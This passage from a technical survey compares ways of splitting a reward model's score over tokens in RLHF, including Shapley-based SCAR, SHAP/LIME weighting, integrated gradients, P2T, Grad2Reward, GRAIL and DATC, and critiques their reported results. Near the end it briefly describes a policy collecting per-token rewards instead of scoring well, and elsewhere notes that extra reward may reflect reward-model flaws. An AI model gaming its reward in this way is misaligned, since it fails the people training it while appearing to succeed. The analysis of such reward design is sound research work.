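Training time depends heavily on the choice of players. On one A100 GPU, 1,000 training steps on the summarisation task took 48 hours with single tokens as players and 7 hours with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, but the team had enough compute for only one run with single tokens, so the five-run average for summaries presumably comes from phrases. In a comparison of one run per method, SCAR with phrases reached a higher reward than ordinary PPO in the same number of GPU hours, despite the extra scoring.

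That result suggests that phrase-level credit is good enough for short summaries. It also weakens the case for exact token-level values, since much coarser ones worked about as well. ICLR 2026 rejected Cao and colleagues' paper on SCAR.

### Combining SHAP and LIME scores

Koo and colleagues worked on the same idea at around the same time, but treated token scores as noisy estimates that need tuning. They took scores from two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. Both methods blank out different subsets of tokens, score each version and fit a simple additive model to the results:

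$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is blank, and $\phi_i$ is the token's score. The methods differ in how they weight the blanked versions in the fit. SHAP's weights lead to Shapley values, while LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original text.

LIME's scores don't have to add up to the response's score. If all eight versions of the film review had equal weight, the fit would give the words scores of −0.75, 0.75 and 2.75, which add up to 2.75 instead of 3.

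Koo and colleagues apply a softmax to the token scores so that the rewards again add up to the response's score. The softmax turns the token scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token's reward is its share multiplied by the response's score. For the film review's Shapley values, the shares are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.86, so the rewards are about (0.08, 0.35, 2.57).

This step discards the main advantage of Shapley values over attention, because "slow" now has a positive reward. As with ABC, the problem is worse when a response's score is negative, because the best word then gets the largest penalty. Average rewards in the experiments were well above zero, which limits how often this happened.

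The last step is to decide how much weight to give SHAP, LIME, attention and the terminal reward. The weights add up to 1, and the team searched for good ones with Bayesian optimisation. This technique builds a statistical model of how well each setting is likely to perform and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Each trial had these steps:

1. The optimiser proposes a set of weights.
2. PPO trains the policy for ten batches of eight prompts with the resulting token rewards.
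3. The average reward on validation prompts becomes the trial's result, and the optimiser updates its model.

After 25 trials, the team did a full PPO run with the best weights. The search used 2,000 training prompts, and the team estimates that the two stages together go through the data at most twice. In both stages, SHAP or LIME also has to call the reward model many times for every response.

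The experiments used OpenLLaMA 7B on HH-RLHF and Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length. The rows marked "fixed" use a hand-set weight of 0.8 on the token scores.

| Source of token rewards | HH reward | HH win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
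|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| SHAP, fixed | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, optimised | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME, optimised | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

The combination of SHAP and LIME had the highest test reward on both datasets, and its win rates were more than 7 points above those of the terminal reward. With fixed weights, SHAP raised the win rate by 5 points on HH-RLHF but lowered it by 4 on UltraFeedback.

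The search probably did not find good weights. Adding attention lowered all four figures, although the optimiser could have given attention a weight of 0 and matched the row above. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the small number of trials. On UltraFeedback, optimising the weights for SHAP or LIME alone reduced the test reward from 4.46 to 4.37, even though the search was meant to maximise reward.

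The design of the search may be partly responsible. To save time, each trial continued from the best policy found so far, so a later trial's weights could look good because of training done under earlier weights. Koo and colleagues also tuned only the token rewards this way, so part of the advantage over the terminal reward may come from having 25 attempts at choosing a setting.

### The score of an empty response

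Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to the full score only if the empty coalition is worth 0. Cao and colleagues define it as 0, and Koo and colleagues assume the same in their worked example. But there is no reason for a real reward model to score a blank response at 0. Huang's team found that reward models' outputs at early tokens were almost always negative, so a blank response may well score below 0 too.

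SHAP doesn't assume a value of 0. Its code runs the model on the fully blanked input and uses that output as the baseline. The values it returns therefore add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i = r(x,y) - r(x,\text{blank})$$

Cao and colleagues use SHAP for the calculation but state that the shares add up to $r(x,y)$, without explaining how they reconcile the two. In the example with "disturbing to sit through", the printed rewards add up to 9.6, while the terminal reward is 10.0. The difference could come from a missing baseline or from rounding 17 rewards to one decimal place.

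If SCAR uses SHAP's values unchanged as rewards, a response's length can affect its total reward. SCAR fills each removed position with a space, so a longer response has a longer blank version. If a blank of 20 tokens scores −3 and one of 200 tokens scores −5, the longer response gains 2 points from its length alone. If every response to a prompt had the same blank version, the baseline would depend only on the prompt and the split would still be conserving, like RED's. SHAP has an option that collapses neighbouring blanks into one, which would prevent the length effect.

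Alternatively, SCAR could force the baseline to 0. The total is then correct, but each of the $N$ units gets an extra $r(x,\text{blank})/N$. Suppose the blank film review scores −3. With a baseline of −3, the Shapley values are (1/3, 11/6, 23/6), which add up to 6. With a forced baseline of 0, they are (−2/3, 5/6, 17/6), so every word gets 1 point less and "slow" changes from a helpful word to a harmful one. A word with no effect on any text would get −1, which violates the null player axiom.

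A simple remedy is to keep SHAP's baseline and add it as a separate reward at the last token. The total then equals $r(x,y)$ exactly, whatever the length of the blank, and the units keep their correct values.

### Scoring text with gaps

Like RED, SCAR needs scores for incomplete responses, which reward models judge poorly. Only one of the $2^N$ coalitions is the complete response. Most of the others have gaps in the middle, which makes them less like the reward model's training data than RED's prefixes, because prefixes read like normal text until they stop. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's two lead authors, criticizes earlier methods for needing such scores and presents SCAR as the solution, but later lists the need for meaningful scores on partial text as a limitation.

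Deleting a word can also change the meaning of the words around it. Without "but", the film review becomes "slow moving", which reads as a complaint about the pace. The table gives "slow moving" a score of 1, but a reward model might well give it −2. The Shapley values would then be (−7/6, 11/6, 7/3), and the reward for "but" would more than double because of a text the policy never wrote. RED's rewards would stay the same, since "slow moving" isn't a prefix of the review.

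Cao and colleagues mention a better definition of a coalition's value, which is the average score of many completions that keep the units in $S$ and let the policy fill in the rest. The reward model would then score only complete texts, but every coalition would need its own set of samples, so SCAR uses blanks instead.

Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* by scoring only coalitions of neighbouring segments. In the film review, this would rule out "slow moving" and keep "slow but" and "but moving". They developed the method for models that make personalised recommendations.

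Blanking fails when the reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer, as is common in mathematics. A coalition gets the reward if it contains the answer and nothing otherwise, so all the credit goes to the answer and none to the reasoning that led to it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR may not suit such rewards. *SSVPO* (Li, 2026) adapts Shapley values to reasoning by measuring what each step contributes when the steps are reordered. It improved accuracy by up to 11.6% across seven benchmarks and used up to 18.1% fewer tokens.

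### Fair shares and useful rewards

The axioms describe a fair division of a payoff that the players have already earned. Reinforcement learning needs each token's advantage instead.

Symmetry is the problematic axiom because it can reward repetition. Suppose a response gives the correct answer in one sentence and repeats it in another, and the score is 3 with either sentence or both, and 0 with neither. Symmetry requires equal rewards, so each sentence gets 1.5. Rewarding each sentence for how much it raises the score in order of appearance gives 3 to the first and 0 to the second. The 0 is more useful because the second sentence didn't raise the score.

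With Shapley values, the policy gets another 1.5 points for repeating itself. Because the Shapley split is non-causal, the repetition also lowers the first sentence's reward from 3 to 1.5, which keeps the total at 3. However, the second sentence's reward-to-go excludes the first sentence's reward, so an update based on reward-to-go counts only the gain and encourages repetition. The sections on optimal policies and PPO return to this problem.

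Some variants of the Shapley value drop symmetry. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020) averages only over coalitions that fit what is known about the causal order of the inputs. The words of a response have a fixed order, so only one order of arrival would remain, and the method would reduce to RED's rule.

*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies Shapley values to tasks in which a model proposes a set of candidates, and divides the set's reward among them. Treating players symmetrically suits these candidates better than the ordered tokens of a response, because the reward doesn't depend on how the candidates are arranged. Dividing the reward among candidates instead of tokens also involves far fewer players.

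Another mismatch is that Shapley values compare a token with a blank, which the policy could not have left. Suppose that deleting "the" from a sentence makes it ungrammatical and lowers the score by 1 in every context. The word then has a Shapley value of 1. But if the policy would have written "the" there 99.9% of the time, the word's advantage is close to zero and there is almost nothing to learn from it. Judging whether a token was a good choice requires comparing it with the other tokens the policy might have written in its place.

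## Splitting by gradients and token replacement

Shapley values take a lot of compute because they average a token's effect over every combination of the other tokens. A faster method measures each token's effect once, with all the other tokens in place. Gradients can estimate these effects for every token with little more compute than scoring the response takes.

### Replacing one token at a time

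Occlusion replaces one token with a neutral stand-in, the null token, and records how much the score falls. Let $E = (e_1, \dots, e_N)$ be the response's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the reward model's input. The influence of token $i$ is

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

where $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ has the null token's embedding in position $i$ and $R$ is the reward model's score.

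The film review scores 3. Replacing "slow" alone with a blank, the null token, lowers the score to 2, replacing "but" alone lowers it to 1, and replacing "moving" alone lowers it to −1. The influences of the three words are therefore 1, 2 and 4.

They add up to 7 instead of 3, so occlusion is not conserving. It counts the effect of a combination of words once for each word involved. When words duplicate each other, the total is too low instead. In the earlier example of a response that gives the correct answer twice, removing either sentence changes nothing, so both get 0.

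Multiplying the film review's influences by 3/7 would make them add up to 3, but this method fails when positive and negative influences nearly cancel. For example, influences of 3, −2 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so they must be multiplied by 30 to reach a score of 3, which gives the first token 90 points. The methods below normalise in other ways.

Occlusion is also non-causal, meaning that a token's influence can depend on the tokens after it. "Slow" has an influence of 1 in the full review, but −1 if the review stops at "slow but". However, each text the reward model scores is missing at most one token, so it should be closer to the model's training data than most of the texts used to compute a Shapley value, which have many gaps. Occlusion requires 501 scores for a 500-token response.

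### Estimating every influence at once

A reward model is a differentiable function of its input embeddings, so a first-order Taylor expansion can predict the score after a replacement:

$$R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_\varnothing - e_i)$$

Subtracting this from $R(E)$ gives the estimated influence:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

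The reward model computes the score in one forward pass. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradient at every token. Only these two passes are needed, regardless of the response's length.

The estimate relies on the score changing linearly as the embedding moves from the null token to the word. Suppose instead that the review's score is $-1 + 4(2s - s^2)$, where $s$ runs from 0 for the null token to 1 for "moving". The score rises from −1 to 3, so the true influence is 4. But the gradient at $s = 1$ is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

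### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $E'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} R\big(E' + s(E - E')\big)\, ds$$

For text, they suggest a baseline of all-zero embeddings. In the example with the flat curve, the gradient at each point $s$ is $8(1-s)$, and its integral is 4, the correct influence.

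These attributions always add up to the score difference between the input and the baseline. To prove it, sum the formula over all tokens. By the chain rule, the summed integrand is the rate at which the score changes along the line, so

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{ds} R\big(E' + s(E - E')\big)\, ds = R(E) - R(E')$$

The film review shows how occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values are related. Its table gives scores only for words that are fully present or absent, but one can fill in the values between them. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that "slow", "but" and "moving" are present, independently of each other. The expected score is

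$$F(a,b,c) = -2a + 2c + ab + ac + abc$$

This function is the game's multilinear extension. It matches the table at all eight combinations of 0 and 1, and its product terms represent the effects of combining words. The table below gives each word's gradient at the full review, where $a = b = c = 1$, and its average gradient along the diagonal $a = b = c = s$ from the blank text to the full review.

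| Word | Gradient | At the full review | Average along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | $-2 + b + c + bc$ | 1 | −2/3 |
| but | $a + ac$ | 2 | 5/6 |
| moving | $2 + a + ab$ | 4 | 17/6 |

For any number of words, the gradients at the full review are the occlusion values, and their averages along the diagonal are the Shapley values. At a point $s$ on the diagonal, each of the other words is present with probability $s$, so a particular coalition of $k$ other words has probability $s^k(1-s)^{N-1-k}$. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives $k!\,(N-1-k)!/N!$, which is the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula.

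Other paths also conserve the total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the method still satisfies all its axioms, except possibly symmetry, when another path replaces the straight line. In the film review, one path adds each word fully before starting the next, in reading order. It gives −2, 1 and 4, the same as RED's rewards.

The original paper claimed that its axioms singled out the straight line, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that other sets of axioms do single it out.

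In a real reward model, the attributions no longer match Shapley values because the score is not multilinear in the embeddings. Halfway along the line, the input consists of half-strength embeddings that don't correspond to any text. The attributions still sum exactly to the difference between the response's score and the baseline's, but the baseline's score may change with the response's length, as it can for SHAP's blanked text. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but a score of zero has no special meaning for a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary.

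Integrated gradients also need a forward and a backward pass for every point on the path. They are rarely used in RLHF. Koo and colleagues, for example, used SHAP and LIME instead. However, one version of the next method does use integrated gradients.

### P2T: from step rewards to token rewards

*Process-to-Token* (P2T) is the method of *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, which appeared at CVPR 2026. It takes the step scores of a process reward model and distributes each one over the step's tokens. The team revised the paper in October 2026, and the revised version works as follows:

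1. The process reward model gives step $s$ a score $\mathcal{R}_s$, based on the solution up to the end of that step.
2. One backward pass estimates the influence $I_i$ of each token in the step, with the padding token as the null token.
3. Each token's weight is its share of the total influence, ignoring signs: $w_i = |I_i| / \sum_j |I_j|$.
4. The token's reward is the step's score plus a weighted extra amount: $\mathcal{R}_i = \mathcal{R}_s + \eta\, w_i\, \mathcal{R}_s$, with $\eta = 0.5$.
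5. GRPO computes its usual advantage from the correctness of the final answer, then adds the token's reward to it, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$.

If the film review were a single step with a score of 3 and influences of 1, 2 and 4, its words would get about 3.21, 3.43 and 3.86, for a total of 10.5. Both versions of the paper give every token the full step score before adding anything, so the total grows with the number of tokens. P2T is therefore not conserving, although the conference version states that the token rewards add up to the original score. P2T also adds each reward only to the advantage of its own token, so earlier tokens get no credit for later rewards.

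The team compared GRPO with and without P2T under the same settings. The table gives the average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the average over five benchmarks that combine images and text.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
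| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 54.9% | 57.5% |

P2T helped on every benchmark for every model. In one run it reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the training steps. But plain GRPO had no process reward model, so part of the gain could come from the step scores alone. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 48.0% with the outcome reward, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with the P2T weights. Splitting the score within steps therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained.

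The 3.2-point difference is large for such a small change in reward. The weights in a step add up to 1, so in a 50-token step the average weight is 2%, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the average token's reward rises by only 1%. The reward for a token with ten times the average influence rises by 10%. Once $\eta$ was above zero, its size also mattered little, with accuracy at 53.5% for $\eta = 0.25$ and 53.2% for $\eta = 1$. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

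The choice of process reward model changed accuracy by more than splitting did. Accuracy was 53.8% with ReasonFlux-PRM, 52.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 50.0% with a model from Skywork. All three gave higher accuracy than the outcome reward.

### Choosing a null token

Wu and colleagues also tried four null tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
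| All-zero embedding | 51.4% |
| Token that ends the response | 50.3% |

The end-of-response token did slightly worse than giving every token in a step the same reward (50.6%). The team thinks this is because the token marks an answer as finished, which is relevant to the evaluation. The average and all-zero embeddings don't have this problem, but they are artificial vectors that the reward model never received in training. The padding token is a real token that almost never occurs inside a solution.

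The choice of null token can change the ranking of tokens as well as the size of their scores, because the estimate multiplies the null token's embedding by a different gradient at each position. Suppose the product of gradient and embedding is 1.0 for one word and 0.8 for another. With an all-zero null token, these products are the influences, so the first word ranks higher. If the null token is the padding token instead, and its embedding gives products of 0.2 and −0.4 at the two positions, subtracting these gives influences of 0.8 and 1.2, so the second word ranks higher.

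### Whether to keep the sign

P2T's weights don't depend on whether a token raised or lowered the step's score. Suppose a step scores −2, and its two tokens have influences of +3 and −1. The first token raised the score, yet it gets the larger penalty, −2.75 against −2.25. A signed variant of P2T adds the extra amount for tokens with a positive influence and subtracts it for the others, so the two tokens get −1.25 and −2.25.

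In the revised paper, the signed variant reached 52.6% and the unsigned one 53.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest the signed variant did worse because positive and negative amounts don't balance within a step. Estimation errors could also contribute, since a wrong sign turns a bonus into a penalty, while a wrong magnitude only changes its size.

However, the conference version reports the same two figures for a different comparison, with 52.6% for the one-pass gradient and 53.8% for integrated gradients. It also calculates the weights differently, by applying a softmax to the signed influences. The two versions also give different values for $\alpha$, the weight on the token rewards. It is 0.1 for the Qwen2.5 models in one version and 1 for all models in the other, although the reported accuracies are identical. Without an explanation from the team, the figures don't establish that unsigned weights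 or integrated gradients are better.

The conference version also reports accuracies of 53.8%, 53.4% and 53.0% as $m$ rises from 3 to 5. The equation that defines $m$ is missing, but $m$ is probably the number of points on the path. If so, a more accurate integral didn't improve training.

### Grad2Reward: the gradient of a judge's verdict

Some training setups replace the reward model with a language model that acts as a judge. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits such a judge's verdict over tokens. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge reads the response and outputs "true" or "false", and the response receives the criterion's weight if the output is "true".

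Grad2Reward takes the gradient of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to each token's embedding, and multiplies it by the embedding:

$$b_t = \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)^\top e_t$$

Here $z$ is the verdict and $c$ is the criterion. This is the one-pass estimate with an all-zero null token. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns these scores into shares, and each token earns its share of the criterion's weight:

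$$\tilde r_t = w\,\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

The method repeats this for every criterion the response meets, adds up the results and divides the sum by the total positive weight in the rubric. The split is conserving but non-causal.

A softmax gives a positive share even to tokens that made the verdict less likely. Rubrics partly solve this problem because they can include faults with negative weights. If a response is judged too wordy, the tokens that contributed most to that verdict get the largest penalties, while other tokens can get rewards under other criteria. A criterion that the response fails to meet adds no reward or penalty to any token, which makes sense for an omission because no single token causes it.

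The temperature determines how strongly the gradients affect the split. With scores of 1, 2 and 4 and a reward of 3, the tokens get about 0.13, 0.34 and 2.53 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 10$ they get about 0.87, 0.96 and 1.17, which is close to a uniform split.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with a version of GRPO that gives each token an advantage based on its own reward-to-go. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the final responses. Each arrow in the table goes from GRPO's score to Grad2Reward's on medical and scientific questions.

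| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 39.5 → 44.5 | 46.2 → 49.4 | 47.8 → 51.1 |
| RaR-Medicine | 32.7 → 35.5 | 48.0 → 49.8 | 56.7 → 62.1 |
| ResearchQA | 53.1 → 55.0 | 63.2 → 63.6 | 65.9 → 68.9 |
| RaR-Science | 41.6 → 43.5 | 41.1 → 43.6 | 54.5 → 56.7 |

Grad2Reward won all 12 comparisons, and won all 12 again with a second grader from another company. On HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, it matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many steps. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9.

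To test whether the details of the attribution matter, the team also split the reward using only the length of the gradient vector, measured in two ways. These variants scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench. The paper says that they also beat plain GRPO, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. GRPO actually scored 39.5 on HealthBench, slightly better than both variants. The variants did better than GRPO on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA and worse on RaR-Science. Splitting the reward by gradient size therefore gave no consistent benefit, and the gains depend on multiplying the gradient by the embedding. A uniform split would have been a useful further control.

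The modified GRPO also adds some noise. It subtracts the same average from the reward-to-go at every position, although the reward-to-go falls along any response with positive token rewards. If every response in a group got token rewards of (1, 1, 1), the reward-to-go would be 3, 2 and 1, and the average would be 2. The first token would always have a positive advantage and the last a negative one, whereas plain GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero. These offsets cancel out on average, because they reinforce or suppress whichever token the policy writes at that position.

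For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues applied Grad2Reward to an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution. This is the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. The method had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on five of six benchmarks, but they compared it with process reward models. They didn't include a run that used the outcome model's score alone, so the experiment doesn't show what splitting the score added.

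The paper also describes the reward for that experiment in two incompatible ways. The text multiplies each token's share by the score and adds the full score at the end, for a total of twice the score. The printed algorithm omits the multiplication, so the shares add 1 point to every solution, and the most influential tokens earn a bonus even when the solution is wrong.

### GRAIL: the gradient of the policy's own answer

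*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient without a reward model or judge. It measures how sensitive the policy's probability for its final answer is to each earlier token. For each token, it multiplies the gradient and the embedding element by element, takes the length of the resulting vector and converts that length into a weight between 0.5 and 5, with 1 as the neutral value. It then multiplies GRPO's advantage for the token by this weight.

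GRAIL raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.60 points over GRPO, across five models. For the two Qwen3 models, though, the reported results come from applying the weights only to wrong solutions:

| Weights applied to | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No solutions (GRPO) | 55.20% | 57.72% |
| Correct solutions only | 53.33% | 58.20% |
| Wrong solutions only | 58.86% | 62.04% |
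| All solutions | 58.15% | 58.79% |

GRAIL gained only 1.07 points on the larger model, instead of 4.32, when it was applied to all solutions, as its basic formula prescribes. Pala and colleagues suggest that gradients work better for finding errors than for finding the decisive steps of a correct solution. But the gradient measures only what led the policy to its answer, not whether that answer is right. In both correct and incorrect solutions, the weights were highest at the beginning and end of the reasoning, which the team attributes to position as much as to content.

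When Pala and colleagues took the gradient at the second-to-last layer instead of at the input, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 58.15% to 53.41%, below plain GRPO. Most of the mixing between tokens has already happened by that layer, so the gradient can no longer trace it. This result is relevant to ABC, which uses attention from only the last layer. The team also considered integrated gradients, but judged that they would take too much compute to run on every solution during training.

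### Influence as an input and the effect of making a token likelier

P2T and Grad2Reward compare a token with a null token, so they have the same mismatch with policy updates as Shapley values. When training makes "moving" more likely, the extra probability comes from other words the policy might have written, so the benefit depends on what those words are and how likely they were.

Suppose the policy has written "slow but" and chooses between "moving" and "touching", which both lead to a score of 3. The score without "moving" is −1, so its influence is 4, regardless of the other candidate or how likely each word is. Making "moving" more likely gains nothing here, because "touching" is just as good. If the other candidate is instead "dull", which leads to −3, making "moving" more likely helps a lot when the two words are equally likely, but hardly at all when the policy already chooses "moving"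 99% of the time.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, build a method around this distinction, called DATC. It starts with the same backward pass through the reward model, but compares each candidate token with the policy's average choice instead of a null token. For a candidate $b$ at position $t$, the estimated difference in score is

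$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} R(E)^\top \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\, W_c\Big)$$

where $W_b$ is the candidate's embedding in the reward model and $p_t(c)$ is the policy's probability for candidate $c$. This is an estimate of the advantage, with all the other tokens in the response held fixed.

The next step is to work out how an update changes the probabilities. A policy produces one number, or logit, for each candidate, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the log-probability of the chosen token $y_t$ pushes its own logit up in proportion to $1 - p_t(y_t)$ and every other logit down in proportion to that candidate's probability. Sampling a token has no gradient of its own, so DATC uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. It scores the actual tokens, but computes gradients as if each embedding were the policy's probability-weighted average. The estimated reward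 then changes at a rate of

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. Hu and colleagues call $d_t$ the directional credit. It is positive if making the token more likely should raise the score, and negative if doing so should lower the score. The table gives its value for "moving" in several situations, assuming that $\sigma = 1$ and that the estimated scores are exact.

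| Other candidate | Probability of "moving" | Influence | Advantage | Directional credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touching | 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 50% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| dull | 99% | 4 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| dull | 1% | 4 | 5.94 | 0.12 |

In the first three rows, directional credit rises and falls with the advantage, while influence stays the same. In the last row, a good word that the policy rarely chooses has a large advantage but little directional credit, because a small change in the logits barely changes the probability of a rare word. DATC may therefore give little weight to rare but valuable words.

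### How DATC weights the advantage

DATC leaves the reward alone and weights GRPO's advantage $A$, which all tokens in a response share:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The weights are positive and average 1 over the $T$ tokens, so they preserve the sign and mean of the advantage. A later section covers what this implies for the optimal policy.

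Suppose three tokens have directional credits of −0.5, 0.2 and 1, and $\tau = 1$. If $A = 1$, the weights are about 0.40, 0.81 and 1.79, and training mostly reinforces the third token. If $A = -1$, they are about 1.74, 0.87 and 0.39, and training mostly suppresses the first. In each case, the largest share of the update goes to the token where it should raise the score most. But if the response as a whole did well, a token with negative credit still becomes more likely, though by less than the others.

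Hu and colleagues standardise the credits within each response and raise $\tau$ until every weight lies between 0.25 and 4. Line breaks, other white space and tokens that end the response keep a weight of 1. Unlike several other splits, this one doesn't concentrate on the final token, although ordinary punctuation can still get a high weight.

The experiments used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and reward models from Skywork. "Base" models had only light fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, while "Instruct" models were the developers' finished versions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against fixed reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1. Each arrow goes from the GRPO result to the DATC result.

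| Model | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | 10.87 → 13.35 | 37.39% → 49.57% | 28.49% → 39.31% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 13.75 → 14.43 | 72.80% → 73.66% | 73.60% → 74.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 4.55 → 11.80 | 9.73% → 12.58% | 2.83% → 5.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 19.61 → 24.73 | 21.61% → 27.08% | 8.41% → 9.35% |

DATC also scored higher in all four settings on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10. DATC's figures are averages over three runs, and for Qwen3-14B Instruct, the gains on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are all smaller than one standard deviation between those runs, so only the gain in reward is clear. The largest rise in reward, 7.25 points for Llama-3.1-8B Base, came with a gain of under 3 points on AlpacaEval. As with RED and SCAR, some of the extra reward may reflect flaws in the reward model. Near the end of the Llama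 run, DATC's responses averaged 498 tokens, compared with 605 for GRPO, so longer responses don't explain the extra reward.

To test whether direction matters, the team replaced $d_t$ with a version that uses the sizes of the reward gradient and the update but not whether they point the same way. On Qwen3-14B Base, the reward fell from 3.75 before reinforcement learning to −4.02 after it, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 7.00% to 1.53%.

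This collapse doesn't show that unsigned weights are always harmful. The modified credit is never negative, so when $A$ is negative, the formula gives the largest weights to the tokens with the *smallest* credit. These include tokens the policy was almost certain of, such as words the grammar requires, and suppressing them could easily ruin the text. P2T's unsigned weights instead put the largest penalties on the most influential tokens.

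DATC's calculation also treats the logits at each position as independent, although they share parameters, so an update at one token affects the others. Hu and colleagues checked how much this matters by applying one real update with each method for each of 100 batches of responses. DATC's update had the higher estimated gain in every batch, and the predicted and actual differences in gain had a correlation of 0.59. The "actual" gain was still a gradient-based estimate on fixed responses, not the score of newly written ones.

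DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the GPU time of a whole training run. Like ABC, it requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokeniser, because each candidate's probability has to match an embedding in the reward model. It also needs access to the reward model's gradients, so it can't use a model that returns only a score.

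## When a split leaves the optimal policy unchanged

A split rewards the policy for individual tokens, so the policy might learn to collect token rewards instead of writing responses that score highly. In a familiar example from reinforcement learning, an agent earns a point for every step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back, so its best plan may be to walk back and forth. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures in reward design to rewards of the wrong form. They proved that another form, potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are optimal.

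The ABC, RED and SCAR papers all cite this theorem, as do Koo and colleagues, but it applies only to RED. The other methods depend on a simpler argument about totals.

### Equal totals

Under a conserving split, the token rewards of every response add up to $r(x,y) + c(x)$. The expected total for a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c(x)\right]$$

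The last term depends only on the prompts, which the policy doesn't affect. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. This is RUDDER's return equivalence with a constant added for each prompt. The result holds however the split distributes rewards within the response, even if a token's reward depends on later tokens.

A KL penalty doesn't affect the argument, because a policy pays the same penalty under either reward. The policy that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model has a known formula:

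$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. But doubling every score changes the result, which matters for ABC.
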